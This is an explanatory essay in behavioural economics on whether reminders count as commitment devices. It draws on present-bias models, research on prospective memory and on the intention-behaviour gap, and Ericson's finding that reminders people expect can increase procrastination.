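# Do Reminders to Start a Task Work as Commitment Devices?

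## Why do people fail to start tasks they have decided to do?

A commitment device is an arrangement that people make in advance to hold themselves to a decision, such as a savings account that stays locked until Christmas. A reminder brings a known task back to mind but leaves the person as free as before to ignore it. People use both to get themselves to do what they have already decided to do. They can fail to start for two quite different reasons, and whether a reminder can work as a commitment device depends on which one applies.

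The usual example of the first is in book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in the Greek) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it anyway, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When the song begins, he signals to be released, and two of the men add more rope.

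The second kind of failure is forgetting. Suppose someone has to send in a form by Friday. She has decided to do it and doesn't particularly mind doing it, but it never crosses her mind all week. Ulysses also forgets, later in the same book, when he puts on armour against the monster Scylla even though Circe had told him not to.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine asking each person, at the critical moment, what they want to do. Ulysses at the mast remembers what he decided earlier but now wants something else. The woman, once asked, would remember the form and go and find a pen.

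### Changing one's mind when the moment comes

Economists usually model the change of mind as present bias, which means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now. Plain impatience is not enough to produce it. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate may care very little about next month, but will rank 1 April against 15 April the same way whenever you ask. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, offer a case where most people would not. In February, give someone the choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Virtually everyone would take the seven hours. Ask again on the morning of 1 April, and most of us would put the work off. (This is an appeal to common experience; they did not run it as an experiment.)

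The standard formula for this is short. In the notation of Ericson (2014), in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, a paper that models forgetting and procrastination together, a person judges a stream of good and bad days by

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

u₀ is today's utility, u₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The factor δ (delta) is ordinary discounting, a number at or slightly below 1 that shrinks the value of each further day by the same proportion. The factor β (beta) is applied once to the utility of every later day, however far away it is. If β equals 1, the formula is ordinary discounting and people keep to their plans. If β is below 1, today gets extra weight over all later days, and each later day gets that extra weight when it arrives.

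O'Donoghue and Rabin set β to one half and δ to 1 in their examples. With those values, and each hour of work counted as one unit of cost, β halves both costs in February because both dates are in the future. The seven hours count as 3.5 and the eight hours as 4, so the person prefers the earlier date. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full because they would be worked that day, while the eight hours still count as 4. The person therefore waits, even though they have learned nothing new about the work. A weaker bias would also cause this reversal, as long as β is below seven eighths.

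The Sirens offer pleasure now and harm later, whereas filling out a form takes effort now and brings a benefit later. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that the same tendency makes people act too soon when the pleasure is immediate and too late when the effort is. Starting a task nearly always takes immediate effort. Because the underlying tendency is the same, a story about a man who must be held back can still help explain people who need a push.

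The harm present bias does depends heavily on whether people foresee it in themselves, as "sophisticated" people do and "naive" people do not. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the difference with someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film to do it. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to this person. Someone with no present bias writes the report on the first Saturday, because that film is the least valuable one to miss.

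Now suppose the person has a β of one half and doesn't know it. On the first Saturday, writing the report means missing a film worth 3. Waiting a week means missing one worth 5, but that feels like a loss of only 2.5, so the person decides to wait. On the second Saturday the choice is between losing 5 now and 8 a week later, which feels like 4. On the third it is between 8 now and 13 a week later, which feels like 6.5. The naive person delays each time, sincerely planning to write the report the following week, and so writes it on the last Saturday and misses the best film.

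A sophisticated person with the same β also skips the first Saturday. On the second, they can see that they would put the report off again on the third, so they compare a cost of 5 now with a cost of 13 at the end, which feels like 6.5. This foresight alone is enough to make them write the report that day, without any commitment device. In the general version of the model, when a task's costs come first, a small present bias can severely harm naive people but not sophisticated ones.

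The naive film-goer does not quite fit the usual psychological definition of procrastination, which requires that people delay an intended action while expecting to be worse off for it. *Cross-Subject Predictive Validity for Learning Outcomes of Delayed Start Behavior* (2026) takes this definition from the psychologist Steel. The film-goer thinks each delay is worthwhile. Many real procrastinators presumably feel worse about delaying than the film-goer does, which suggests they are at least partly aware of what they are doing.

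Only someone who distrusts their future self would want to restrict that self's choices. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that economists have therefore taken demand for commitment devices as evidence of sophistication, meaning awareness of one's own self-control problems. O'Donoghue and Rabin see both sophistication and naivety in everyday life. People sign up for Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics, but they also fail to quit smoking today while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin's later paper, *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), therefore models people who are only partly aware of their self-control problems. It finds that such people may procrastinate more on important goals than on unimportant ones. One reason is that they pass over a good option because they plan to do a better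 one, which they never do.

### Not having the task in mind

The woman with the form failed for a different reason. She never weighed today against tomorrow, because her lapse was in prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at a later time. *A Brief Introduction*, written by a memory laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, attributes at least half of everyday forgetting to such lapses, though the figure comes from a 1984 study.

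Cauvin, Moulin and colleagues, in *Laboratory vs. Naturalistic Prospective Memory Task Predictions*, illustrate the idea with someone at a desk who thinks of several things to buy on the way home and, hours later, remembers them when passing the shop. The person has to remember both that there is something to do and what it is. People can do the second perfectly and still fail to carry out the task. The woman, for example, could probably say which drawer her form is in if someone asked her about it.

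Forgetting does more harm when people don't allow for it, and there is evidence that they often don't. In the best-known measurement, Ericson's *Forgetting We Forget* (2011) used choices with money at stake to find out how likely people thought they were to remember to claim a delayed payment. For example, someone who turns down a sure $15 for $20 that they will get only if they remember to claim it is acting as if their chance of remembering is at least 75%, leaving aside attitudes to risk. Ericson's summary reports that people's choices did imply a chance of at least 75%, but only about half of them claimed the money.

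Ericson also cites a study of rebates by Letzler and Tasoff with a wider gap. People expected to claim about 80% of the time but did so about 30% of the time. This gap is harder to attribute to forgetting because claiming a rebate takes some effort, so an unknown part of the shortfall may come from people who remembered but kept putting it off.

The overconfidence also seems to depend on the setting. Cauvin and colleagues asked students at the University of Geneva to predict how well they would remember to do things later. The students underrated themselves in a laboratory task, where they had to press a special key whenever certain words came up on a screen, but overrated themselves in an everyday task outside the laboratory. In an earlier study that Cauvin and colleagues describe, people had to telephone the experimenter at set times over four weeks. The young adults again expected to do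 better than they did, while older adults performed better and predicted more accurately. So the claim that people are overconfident about their memory holds best for young adults and everyday errands.

When the Geneva students judged items one at a time, they had some idea which contents they would recall, but they could not tell which cues would remind them that they had something to do. A person would need to know which cues will work to decide which tasks need a reminder.

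People skip reminders when they don't expect to forget. *The Functions and Dysfunctions of Reminders*, by Fernandes, notes that only about half of shoppers use a shopping list. In a small set of interviews at two Colorado supermarkets, the share was 40%. The main reason was that shoppers thought they would remember without a list, and they were usually overconfident. Naive procrastinators make a similar mistake when they see no need for a commitment device. But a person can make either mistake without the other. For example, someone may know their memory is bad and fill their calendar with alerts, yet still believe that tomorrow they will feel like doing their taxes.

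### How often intentions fail

Psychologists use the term "intention–behaviour gap" for how often people fail to do what they intended. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the share of people with an intention who didn't act on it. Most of the research concerns exercise. *The intention-behaviour gap in physical activity* (2023), a meta-analysis of 25 samples totalling 29,600 people, found that 47.6% of those who intended to exercise didn't. A similar analysis ten years earlier had put the figure at 46%.

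Another approach is to measure how closely the strength of people's intentions tracks what they do. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41, which means intention accounts for about 17% of the variation in behaviour.

Jekauc and colleagues think figures like these are less reliable than they seem. Studies often ask about a vague intention ("exercise regularly over the next six months") and then measure something narrow, such as the minutes of exercise in one week. People's intentions also change. In one set of daily measurements, 71% of the variation in intentions to be active came from day-to-day changes within the same person. Some people counted as failing to act may have dropped the plan well before the day came.

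Exercise also has to be repeated, unlike filling in a form. *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination* looked at a one-off task. It surveyed 547 health workers, of whom 316 intended to have a flu jab, and 96 of those 316 (30%) had not had one the season before. This is weak evidence because it compares people's intentions with what they had already done, rather than what they did next. The exercise figure is the better estimate, though for a harder kind of task.

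The gap between deciding to do a task and starting it, however it is measured, doesn't show how many people forgot the task and how many thought of it and decided against it. The two look the same to observers, who disagree about which they are seeing. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020) found that laypeople regard missed court dates as more intentional than criminal justice professionals do.

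### A signal or a constraint

Forgetting a task and changing one's mind about it have different remedies. A reminder may be enough for someone who forgot, because they still want to do the task. But a person who has changed their mind remembers the task and is choosing not to do it, so they seem to need a constraint that removes the tempting option or makes it less attractive.

New York City's parking tickets show traces of both. In *Forgetting and Heterogeneity in Task Delay* (2016), Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider studied 6.6 million tickets and concluded that forgetting plays a major role in late responses. The city's letters worked mostly as reminders, and their wording hardly mattered. But in *Reminders Work, but for Whom?* (2022), the same economists found that the people least likely to respond to a ticket also reacted least to the letters, while reacting strongly to traditional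 incentives. This doesn't establish that these people are present-biased, because they come disproportionately from disadvantaged groups and some may have been short of money. They also didn't choose the incentives for themselves, as people do with a commitment device.

Homer has a purer case later in the same voyage. Ulysses makes his crew swear not to touch the cattle of the sun god, and he reminds them once they are ashore. They agree again, but contrary winds hold the ship for a month and the food runs out. Eurylochus, one of the two men who had tightened the ropes at the mast, argues for killing the cattle. He admits that the god may sink the ship for it, but says he would rather drown than starve. The starving men may have been right to think so, but they remembered both the cattle and the god, and they would have learned nothing new from a second reminder.

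## Is a reminder a commitment device?

Economists and philosophers define commitment devices in several ways, and a reminder meets some of these definitions but not others. The narrower definitions come from people who were thinking about changes of mind, and they include only devices that would hold someone to a plan after they wanted to abandon it, as the ropes held Ulysses to the mast.

### From Strotz to Elster

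People used commitment devices long before anyone had a theory of them. In *On Anger*, Seneca mentions drinkers who know they get rowdy and so tell their servants beforehand to take them away from the party. Two people working separately developed the theory in the mid-1950s.

The economist Robert Strotz asked when a person who makes a plan today will still want to follow it later. According to *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of research on commitment devices, he found that this happens only if the person discounts the future at a constant rate. Otherwise, the person would want to precommit, which in Strotz's model means limiting the choices they will have later.

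In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, Bermúdez draws the situation as a decision tree. At the first moment, a person can give something up to guarantee the larger, later reward. If they don't, they reach a second moment and choose between that reward and a smaller, earlier one. Someone who only sets a reminder also reaches the second moment, with both rewards still available.

The other was Thomas Schelling, also an economist, who came to the idea of commitment by studying bargaining. A negotiator can gain by visibly giving up options, because the other side then has to adjust. Schelling later applied the idea to people bargaining with themselves. In a lecture printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he thought that people who lose command of themselves cope much as they would if they had to command somebody else, though he declined to say whether a person contains two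 selves.

Much of Schelling's writing on the subject consists of lists of tricks. *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* includes ordering lunch in advance, letting someone else hold your car keys and throwing the keys into the darkness. *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* adds setting a watch a few minutes fast, a trick used by people who are always late. The watch is an odd case because it neither removes an option nor penalizes lateness, so if it works at all, it works by misinforming its owner. A reminder would not look out of place on such a list.

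The philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster had a stricter definition, which Verbeek (2007) gives in *Rational Self-Commitment*. On this definition, people commit themselves when they act now to remove at least one of their later options without adding any new ones. Verbeek's Ulysses is an office worker who wants to get home for dinner, but whose route home passes a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call him in. On Elster's view, he should take another street. Suppose that he keeps to his usual route and, though he hasn't forgotten dinner, sets his phone to buzz with the word "dinner" at the door of the bar. He can still go in, so the reminder doesn't meet Elster's definition.

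Elster's own conditions, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), are looser than this one-line version, and a reminder comes closer to meeting them. The person must carry out one decision to make it more likely that they will carry out another, and must do so by starting a causal process in the outside world, which rules out simply resolving harder. An alarm set on Monday for Thursday satisfies both conditions. But Elster also required the first act to face less resistance than the second would have faced without it. The woman who forgot her form had no resistance to overcome, so a reminder that only prevents forgetting seems to fail this condition.

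### Wide and narrow definitions

Bryan and colleagues' 2009 paper contains a wide definition of a commitment device and a narrow one. The wide definition, in the paper's abstract, covers any arrangement that people enter into to make it easier to fulfil their own plans. The narrow one, in the section on definitions, adds three conditions. The arrangement must restrict a person's later choices by making some more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". Its main aim must be to help the person carry out plans that they themselves might upset, and it must have no strategic purpose towards anyone else.

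They write that they had hoped to define the term in one line, but found that the same purchase can be a commitment device for one person and not for another. A season ticket to the opera may be one if you buy it to make yourself go, but not if you buy it to keep your husband away from the football.

A reminder that people set for themselves easily meets the definition in the abstract and most of the narrow one, since forgetful people can undermine their own plans and their alarms are not meant to influence anyone else. It fails the narrow definition's requirement about expense, because the woman faces no greater penalty for leaving the form in its drawer after her phone buzzes than before.

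The version of the review that the three published in 2010 appears to keep the clause about expense, since Schilbach's MIT lecture slides, *Psychology and Economics* (2020), cite it beside a definition with the same wording. That definition also replaces the question about motive with a test: would the person pay something now to make those choices more expensive, even if they got nothing else for the money? People who pay for reminder apps are paying to be told about the deadline, and very few of them would pay extra to make missing it hurt more.

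Other papers draw the line more strictly or more loosely. *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices* (Robinson, Pons and colleagues, 2018) counts something as a commitment device only if it is voluntary, imposes a penalty for failing, and offers no extra benefit for succeeding. *Language-based Games* (2013), a game theory paper, is looser. In its example, Alice puts a book on top of her keys so that she is less likely to leave without it. The same framework covers commitment devices such as a year's gym membership, because in both cases Alice does something now that makes a later action more likely.

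That is also true of going to bed early. If "commitment device" covers every sensible preparation, the term can't help anyone decide whether they need a shopping list or a locked savings account. The narrow sense is more useful here because it covers only arrangements that could still work on someone who remembers the plan but no longer wants to follow it.

Commitment devices in the narrow sense still vary a lot in strength. A hard commitment removes an option or attaches a material penalty to it, while the only consequence of breaking a soft commitment is guilt, embarrassment or a broken promise. Bryan and colleagues treat this as a spectrum, with the hardest devices carrying a penalty so large that it effectively removes the option. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) instead counts penalties as soft and only the removal of options as hard. Even a familiar device can be difficult to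 classify. Schelling (1980) described the protection that a bank gives a Christmas savings account as "ceremonial barriers", which suggests that a determined customer could get past them.

Among commitment devices, reminders most resemble soft commitments. Bryan and colleagues' example of a soft commitment is a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". The saver can presumably withdraw the money freely, so the label changes only what they see when they are about to spend it. If the label commits them to anything, it must be because spending the money on something else would feel like breaking their word.

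Bryan and colleagues admit that economists have no good theory of how soft commitments work. Economists can fit them into the standard model of present bias, where a person's successive selves play a game against each other. Such a game can settle into infinitely many patterns of behaviour, and a soft commitment might help select one. But it is unclear why the later selves wouldn't treat the commitment as cheap talk.

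### The argument against reminders

With the narrow definition in place, the case against reminders is short:

1. A commitment device changes the options a person will have later, or what those options will cost or pay.
2. A reminder changes only what comes to mind.
3. So a reminder is not a commitment device.

An example from Bryan and colleagues shows why the first premise matters. Before a ten-mile training run, Rachel signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. Suppose that by mile seven, running the rest seems worth $50 to her and the effort feels like a cost of $80. She would walk if she hadn't signed the contract, but running now also saves her $1,000, so she keeps going.

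Now replace the contract with a friend who cycles alongside and calls out that she had planned to run. Rachel knows that. The run still seems worth $50 and still feels like $80, so she walks. The woman with the form is in the opposite position. Sending it in is already worth the trouble to her, and a penalty for missing the deadline would do nothing on the day if she forgot about the penalty as well. (One of $1,000 would probably stick in her mind.)

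Anyone who prefers the wide definition will reject the first premise. The second is true of reminders as defined here, but many products sold as reminders do more. The blog The Dangerous Economist (2026) mentions the Westclox Siesta, a 1930s clock whose second, "more insistent" alarm went off ten minutes after the first. A phone that buzzes every five minutes until its owner ticks off a task goes further. If people would start the task just to stop the buzzing, the buzzing is a small penalty and the phone is a weak commitment device.

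A message can also give someone new information. If the cycling friend tells Rachel that her race is a week earlier than she thought, she may decide that the run is worth $100 after all. She would then run because of what she learned, not because anyone added a penalty for walking.

One objection to the second premise is that ignoring a reminder carries a psychological penalty. People who swipe away their own gym alarm often feel bad about it. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) offers an explanation for feelings like this. People remember their past motives and feelings imperfectly, so they judge their own willpower by what they did. A lapse then becomes a precedent that makes the next lapse more likely. On that account, refusing to go to the gym presumably reflects worse on one's willpower than forgetting to go. The alarm turns forgetting into refusing, so it seems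 to increase the penalty for staying at home. *Count on Commitment*, a brief on savings products from Innovations for Poverty Action, treats letting oneself down as the kind of penalty that a soft commitment carries.

The reply is that the guilt comes from the promise behind the signal. Suppose two people's phones show "Time for the gym" at six o'clock. One set the alarm on Sunday after resolving to go. The other is looking at an advertisement from a gym they never joined, and feels no guilt. If the first person's phone is dead, but they remember the gym at six and stay on the sofa anyway, they have as much to feel guilty about as if it had buzzed. *Unbreakable Resolutions as an Effective Tactic for Self-Control* defines a resolution as a promise to oneself, and treats the firmest resolutions as commitment devices in their own right, with any further tactics secondary or unnecessary.

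The reply seems right about where the guilt comes from, but the alarm still matters. Without it, a person might forget the gym and break the promise without noticing. The promise creates the penalty, and the alarm makes the person more likely to face it in time to act. Together they can be a soft commitment that works where the promise alone would have failed. Someone who sets the alarm because they know they would be ashamed to ignore it is precommitting a little, which they couldn't do with an alarm and no promise.

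A second objection starts from the idea that an option nobody thinks of isn't a live option. Nothing prevented the woman from sending in her form at any point that week, but in practice she was never going to. Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) gives this objection some support. It lists several ways people bind themselves, including removing options, making them costly or slow to obtain, and keeping oneself from knowing that they exist. Seneca describes how Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found folders of letters to his rival Pompey from men who had been neutral or on the other side, and burned them rather than risk getting angry. If people can bind themselves by keeping something out of mind, then bringing something to mind would seem to change their options too.

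Perhaps a reminder does change the woman's options, but only by adding to them. Caesar lost the chance to punish particular men for what they had written when he burned the letters. When the woman's phone buzzes, she gains the option of filling in the form and can still leave it in the drawer. Under Elster's 1979 conditions, an act that changes a person's later options is not binding if the new set includes the old one. The objection therefore doesn't make the reminder a commitment device, since the reminder gives her more options if forgotten ones don't count and leaves her with the same ones if they do.

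The philosopher Scott Shapiro's view of decisions suggests another argument that a reminder can be a commitment device, though Shapiro was not writing about reminders. As Verbeek reports it, Shapiro holds that a genuine decision removes the alternatives. Once Ulysses has really decided to go home, he can no longer go to the bar. A reminder might then be all he needs, because he only has to recall a decision that already binds him. Verbeek objects that deciding would then be enough to cure weakness of will, since anyone who decided to do the right thing would always do it. In Verbeek's own view, the earlier plan makes it irrational for Ulysses to go into the bar, but he can still do so. Whether an earlier decision can make a later choice irrational is itself disputed.

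### Six prompts

Everyday prompts often do more than remind someone of a task. To judge whether one is a commitment device, it helps to ask who imposed it and what else it changes.

| Prompt | Who imposes it | What it changes | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone notification | The person who set it | Nothing else | Reminder |
| Alarm clock across the room | The sleeper | Nobody can silence it from bed | Hard commitment, but a weak one |
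| Calendar entry that colleagues can see | The person who wrote it | Colleagues may notice a lapse | Soft commitment, if the person wanted them to |
| Booked appointment with a reminder call | The patient books and the clinic calls | The booking creates an obligation, and the call changes nothing else | Possible commitment device plus a reminder |
| Screen locked until work begins | The user | Other uses of the screen are unavailable | Hard commitment |
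| Prompt from an employer | The employer | Depends on what happens to people who ignore it | Not self-binding |

The alarm clock was one of Schelling's favourite examples. The bell is the same wherever the clock stands, so the commitment comes from putting it out of reach. Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels, makes the distance unpredictable. According to *Clever Clocky combats oversleeping* (2005), it jumps off the bedside table and rolls out of sight when the sleeper presses the snooze bar, and the sleeper has to find it when it rings again. Schilbach lists Clocky as a commitment device. The Dangerous Economist describes a phone app that uses money instead. It charges users unless they scan the bar code on a shampoo bottle within three minutes. All of these devices bind people only to the first step, getting out of bed, since nothing prevents them from going back afterwards.

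The calendar entry resembles "submit to surveillance", an item on Schelling's list, but only if other people look at it. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* accepts that commitments may work through what other people think of us, but says that standard models of self-control don't predict such effects without further psychological assumptions. To count as a commitment device, the entry must also be shared for the purpose of holding oneself to the task. If the office software shares everyone's calendar by default, people who type "finish report" into it may be just as embarrassed if they don't finish, but they haven't committed themselves to anything.

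Whether an appointment is a commitment device also depends on why the person made it. Bryan and colleagues exclude most advance bookings, such as flights and concert tickets, because people seldom make them to control themselves. Someone who books a blood test because they would otherwise keep putting it off is using the booking as a commitment device. *Appointments* (2021), which reports experiments on HIV testing, treats appointments this way. A call from the clinic the day before makes the patient less likely to forget, but it doesn't make missing the appointment any worse for them unless the caller mentions a fee they didn't know about.

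The locked screen is a gate, a design that withholds something a person wants until they have started or done a task. It is close to web-blocking software, which Laibson (2018) lists among "common pure commitments". A blocker set for an hour keeps the distraction away for the whole hour, whether or not its owner works. A gate that opens when work begins gives the distraction back at once, so someone could type a single sentence and stop working. This kind of gate therefore suits people who work happily once they have started, but is nearly useless for people who don't.

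The employer's prompt may be the most effective of the six, particularly if people who ignore it get into trouble. It still isn't self-binding, because the person it acts on did not choose it. *Loose knots*, a study of saving for school costs in Uganda, describes people who take up a commitment device as exercising their agency at the start to limit their choices later. An employee who gets an automatic message every Friday has not done this. She may never have intended to do the task, in which case the message protects no earlier decision of hers, and if she does the task, she is carrying out her employer's decision.

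Laibson notes that naive people would never choose to bind themselves unless they got something in return, but a prompt imposed on them can still work. So, unlike demand for a commitment device, drivers' responses to New York's parking-ticket letters can't show that they wanted help with their self-control.

An employer can still run a commitment device, as long as the employees choose it. Schilbach describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues with data-entry workers in India. The ordinary contract paid a fixed rate for each piece of work. Under the alternative, workers set themselves a daily target, and the employer paid the same rate if they reached it but only half if they fell short. They could set the target at zero, which made the two contracts identical. A higher target could never earn them more for the same work, so the obvious reason to choose one was to make themselves work harder.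 Workers chose a target above zero 36% of the time.

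## Can a reminder make a procrastinator less likely to act?

The woman who forgot her form would have filled it in if she had thought of it, while the naive film-goer remembered the report every week and still put it off. Many procrastinators have both problems, because each day's delay gives them another chance to forget. Ericson's 2014 paper models both problems together, using the formula for present bias given earlier. In the model, a reminder can leave a procrastinator worse off. Ericson went further in the abstract of the revised 2017 version, writing that reminders people expect can make them less likely to do the task at all.

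The idea is that the fear of forgetting gives people a reason to act now, and a promised reminder takes that reason away.

### Why a promised reminder can cause delay

Ericson considers a task that a person can do only once. On any day when they remember it, they can do it or wait. Doing it has a cost, c, that day and brings a benefit, y, the next day. If they remember the task today, the chance that they will still remember it tomorrow is ρ (rho). If ρ is 0.8, the chance of still remembering is 0.64 after two days and 0.51 after three. Once they forget the task, they never remember it again unless somebody reminds them.

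People can misjudge ρ, their probability of remembering the task tomorrow, and they decide whether to act today based on their own estimate of it.

Suppose Owen can switch to a cheaper phone contract. The paperwork takes effort equal to 5 units of utility, and the savings are worth 10. His β is 0.7, so he counts anything after today at 70% of its value, and his δ is just under 1, close enough to ignore. He is naive, meaning he expects to have no present bias tomorrow.

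If Owen switches today, the cost counts in full and the benefit counts as 7, which makes switching worth 2. If he plans to switch tomorrow, the cost and the benefit are both in the future, so the net gain of 5 counts as 3.5. But he gets it only if he remembers. Waiting therefore seems worth 3.5 times his perceived chance of remembering, and he switches today only if

2 > 3.5 × (perceived ρ)

This means that he acts today if he thinks his chance of remembering is below about 0.57.

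Say Owen has a ρ of 0.5 and knows it. Without reminders, waiting seems worth only 1.75, so he switches today. Now suppose the phone company promises to text him every day until he switches. His chance of remembering rises to 1, waiting seems worth 3.5, and he decides to switch tomorrow. The sums are the same every day, so if the offer has no deadline, he never switches, even though he gets a daily text and always means to switch tomorrow.

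A deadline makes the daily texts much less harmful. If the offer ends in five days, Owen waits until the last day, when he has to choose between switching now and never switching. Switching is still worth 2 to him, so he does it.

Unreliable reminders can do more harm than perfect ones. Ericson gives the example of a to-do list, which its owner may lose or stop looking at. Suppose a list raises Owen's ρ from 0.5 to 0.8, and he knows it. Waiting now seems worth 2.8, so he puts off switching until the deadline, and the chance that he still remembers by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Although the list improves his memory, it cuts his chance of switching from 100% to 33%.

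He would do even worse if he only imagined the improvement. With a real ρ of 0.5 and a perceived ρ of 0.8, he would wait in the same way and have a 3% chance of remembering on the last day. Ericson proves that slight overconfidence about memory causes almost no loss for people without present bias but a real loss for people with it, because they were already waiting too long.

Someone with no present bias would switch on the first day regardless of their memory, because the task would be worth 5 to them today and at most 5 tomorrow.

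If the forgetful Owen were promised a single text on the last day, he would also wait, but he would switch when it arrived and lose only five days of slightly lower phone bills. So an expected reminder prevents him from switching only if it leads him to wait and then either fails to reach him at the deadline or comes with no deadline.

### People who know that they procrastinate

A sophisticated Owen can't be certain that he will switch tomorrow, because he knows he will want to wait again then. Suppose his ρ is 0.8, he knows it, and there is no deadline. He can't expect to switch whenever he remembers, because if he did, he would rather leave it until tomorrow (2.8 against 2). He also can't expect never to switch, because if he did, he would rather switch today.

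Ericson concentrates on a pattern between these two, in which Owen switches with some fixed probability on each day that he remembers. This is stable only if he is indifferent between switching today and waiting, which happens when waiting leaves him with a 57% chance of ever switching, because 57% of 3.5 is 2. With a ρ of 0.8, a one-in-three chance of switching on each day he remembers produces that 57%.

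Counting today's one-in-three chance as well, his overall chance of ever switching is 71%. Ericson measures welfare as the person would judge it in advance, before any present bias applies, so a completed switch is worth 5 and the opportunity is worth 71% of that, about 3.57. With δ left out, the general formula is

value = (βy − c) / (βρ)

Here that is 2 divided by 0.7ρ. Surprisingly, a better memory makes the opportunity worth less, because ρ is in the denominator. If Owen's ρ rises to 0.9, waiting becomes safer, so he has to act less often to stay indifferent. On days when he remembers, he now switches only about 15% of the time. His overall chance of switching falls to 63%, and the value falls to 3.17. As ρ approaches 1, the value falls towards 2.86.

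In this case Owen would be right to refuse a free reminder service. Ericson therefore describes limited memory as a commitment device. A familiar example is the thought "I'd better do this now or I'll forget".

A bad memory isn't a commitment device under the narrow definition, because nobody arranges to have one in order to control themselves. Refusing a reminder might be one, though. If Owen turns down the texts so that he will be afraid to wait, he is deliberately making delay riskier for his later self, much as he would by setting himself a deadline. In that case, accepting the texts would undo a commitment.

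This result is less robust than the one for naive people, because it depends on Owen acting at random. Ericson's model also allows a sophisticated person to follow a cycle. With a ρ of 0.8, Owen could act on every third day. With a ρ of 0.95, he could let eleven days pass between the days when he would act. If today is a day when he would act, he switches at once and his memory makes no difference.

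If there is a deadline in five days, he can plan backwards from it. With a ρ of 0.8, he knows that if he still remembers in two days, he will switch then rather than risk forgetting over the next three. His chance of remembering until then is 64%. With a ρ of 0.95, he would wait until the deadline, with a 77% chance of still remembering. The better memory makes him switch later but makes him more likely to switch at all.

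### When should a reminder come?

A promised reminder does harm by changing what people do before it arrives. A surprise reminder can't have that effect, and in Ericson's model it never makes anyone worse off.

The timing of a reminder still matters. The naive Owen with a real and perceived ρ of 0.8 has a 33% chance of switching by a deadline five days away. If the company sends him one unexpected text three days before the deadline, he certainly remembers the offer, but waiting still seems worth 2.8 and switching only 2, so he puts it off again and has three more days to forget. Even so, his chance of switching rises to 51%. If the text comes on the last day instead, he can't put it off any longer, so he switches for certain.

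In the fuller version of the model, the cost varies from day to day, so it can make sense for anyone to wait for a day when it is lower. Ericson simulated people with a ρ of 0.9 who face a task with a deadline in the fifteenth period, a benefit of 1 and a cost that falls randomly between 0.4 and 0.6. Those without present bias have a 74% chance of acting in the first period. If they haven't acted by the fourth, they have probably forgotten, and that is the best time to remind them. Naive people with a β of 0.8 have only a 19% chance of acting in the first period, and the best time to remind them is the last period.

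That last result depends partly on the numbers used. The task costs at most 0.6, and the benefit feels like 0.79 to the naive person, so they are never too busy to act on the last day. Real people sometimes are. For example, a reminder that arrives on the day of the deadline is too late to help a parent with a sick child at home. Ericson recognises this trade-off, though it has little effect in the simulation.

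InvestmentNews' *Two foolproof tricks for financial procrastinators* reports that Ericson advises making reminders a surprise and sending them right before the deadline. A reminder that comes more than a week early leaves people too much time to put the task off again.

The first part of this advice would be hard to follow for long. If a pension company sends a surprise email every December, its customers will soon start waiting for it. The model also assumes that a surprise reminder doesn't change people's expectations, but someone who has just received one may well expect another. Unless people forget that they set an alarm, a surprise reminder has to come from someone else, whereas people who precommit make the arrangement themselves.

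People without present bias do better if they know that a reminder is coming, because they can wait for a convenient day without worrying about forgetting. An unexpected reminder still helps them, but less. An organisation that writes to thousands of customers at once will reach people with and without present bias, and it usually can't tell them apart.

### Putting off the reminder itself

Ericson also wanted to explain why people don't solve the problem themselves. Calendars and phone alarms cost almost nothing, yet small reminders from other people can have sizeable effects.

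In the model, someone with no present bias and accurate beliefs about their memory never loses more by forgetting than they would by setting up a reliable reminder. If they stood to lose more, they would set one up straight away, because they have nothing to gain by waiting.

For a naive person there is no such limit, because setting up a reminder is also a small task that takes effort now and helps only later. Suppose someone has a task worth 5 that they can't do for another thirty days, and each day they have a 1% chance of forgetting it for good. Setting an alarm takes effort worth 0.2. If they leave the alarm until tomorrow, a β of 0.7 makes that effort feel like 0.14, a saving of 0.06. Waiting also adds a 1% chance of losing 5, an expected loss of 0.05 that feels like 0.035. Because the saving feels larger than the loss, they put off the alarm until tomorrow, and do the same the next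 day.

Each of these decisions is a tiny mistake, but after thirty days the person has only a 74% chance of still remembering the task. They have given up 1.3 on average to avoid an effort of 0.2.

In the model, people may go without a reminder because they overrate their memory, because they keep putting off setting one, or, in the unusual case of the sophisticated Owen, because they are better off without it. A naive person can also make the opposite mistake by writing down a task that they would otherwise have done immediately.

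### How much depends on the assumptions?

Ericson deliberately simplifies the model by assuming that forgetting is permanent. He cites psychological evidence that once people have forgotten something, they are much less likely to recall it later, and he treats brief lapses separately, as days when the task is impossible. If people often remember a forgotten task without prompting, they have less reason to fear forgetting it, so a reminder removes less of their incentive to act right away.

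Altmann, Traxler and Weinschenk (2017), in *Deadlines and Cognitive Limitations*, studied patients at a dental clinic who had to phone to arrange a check-up. Some could earn a reward only by phoning within one or three weeks, while others had no deadline. If patients never forgot, those with a deadline should have become more likely to phone as it approached. Instead, the daily chance that a patient who hadn't yet phoned would do so either fell steadily or fell and then rose.

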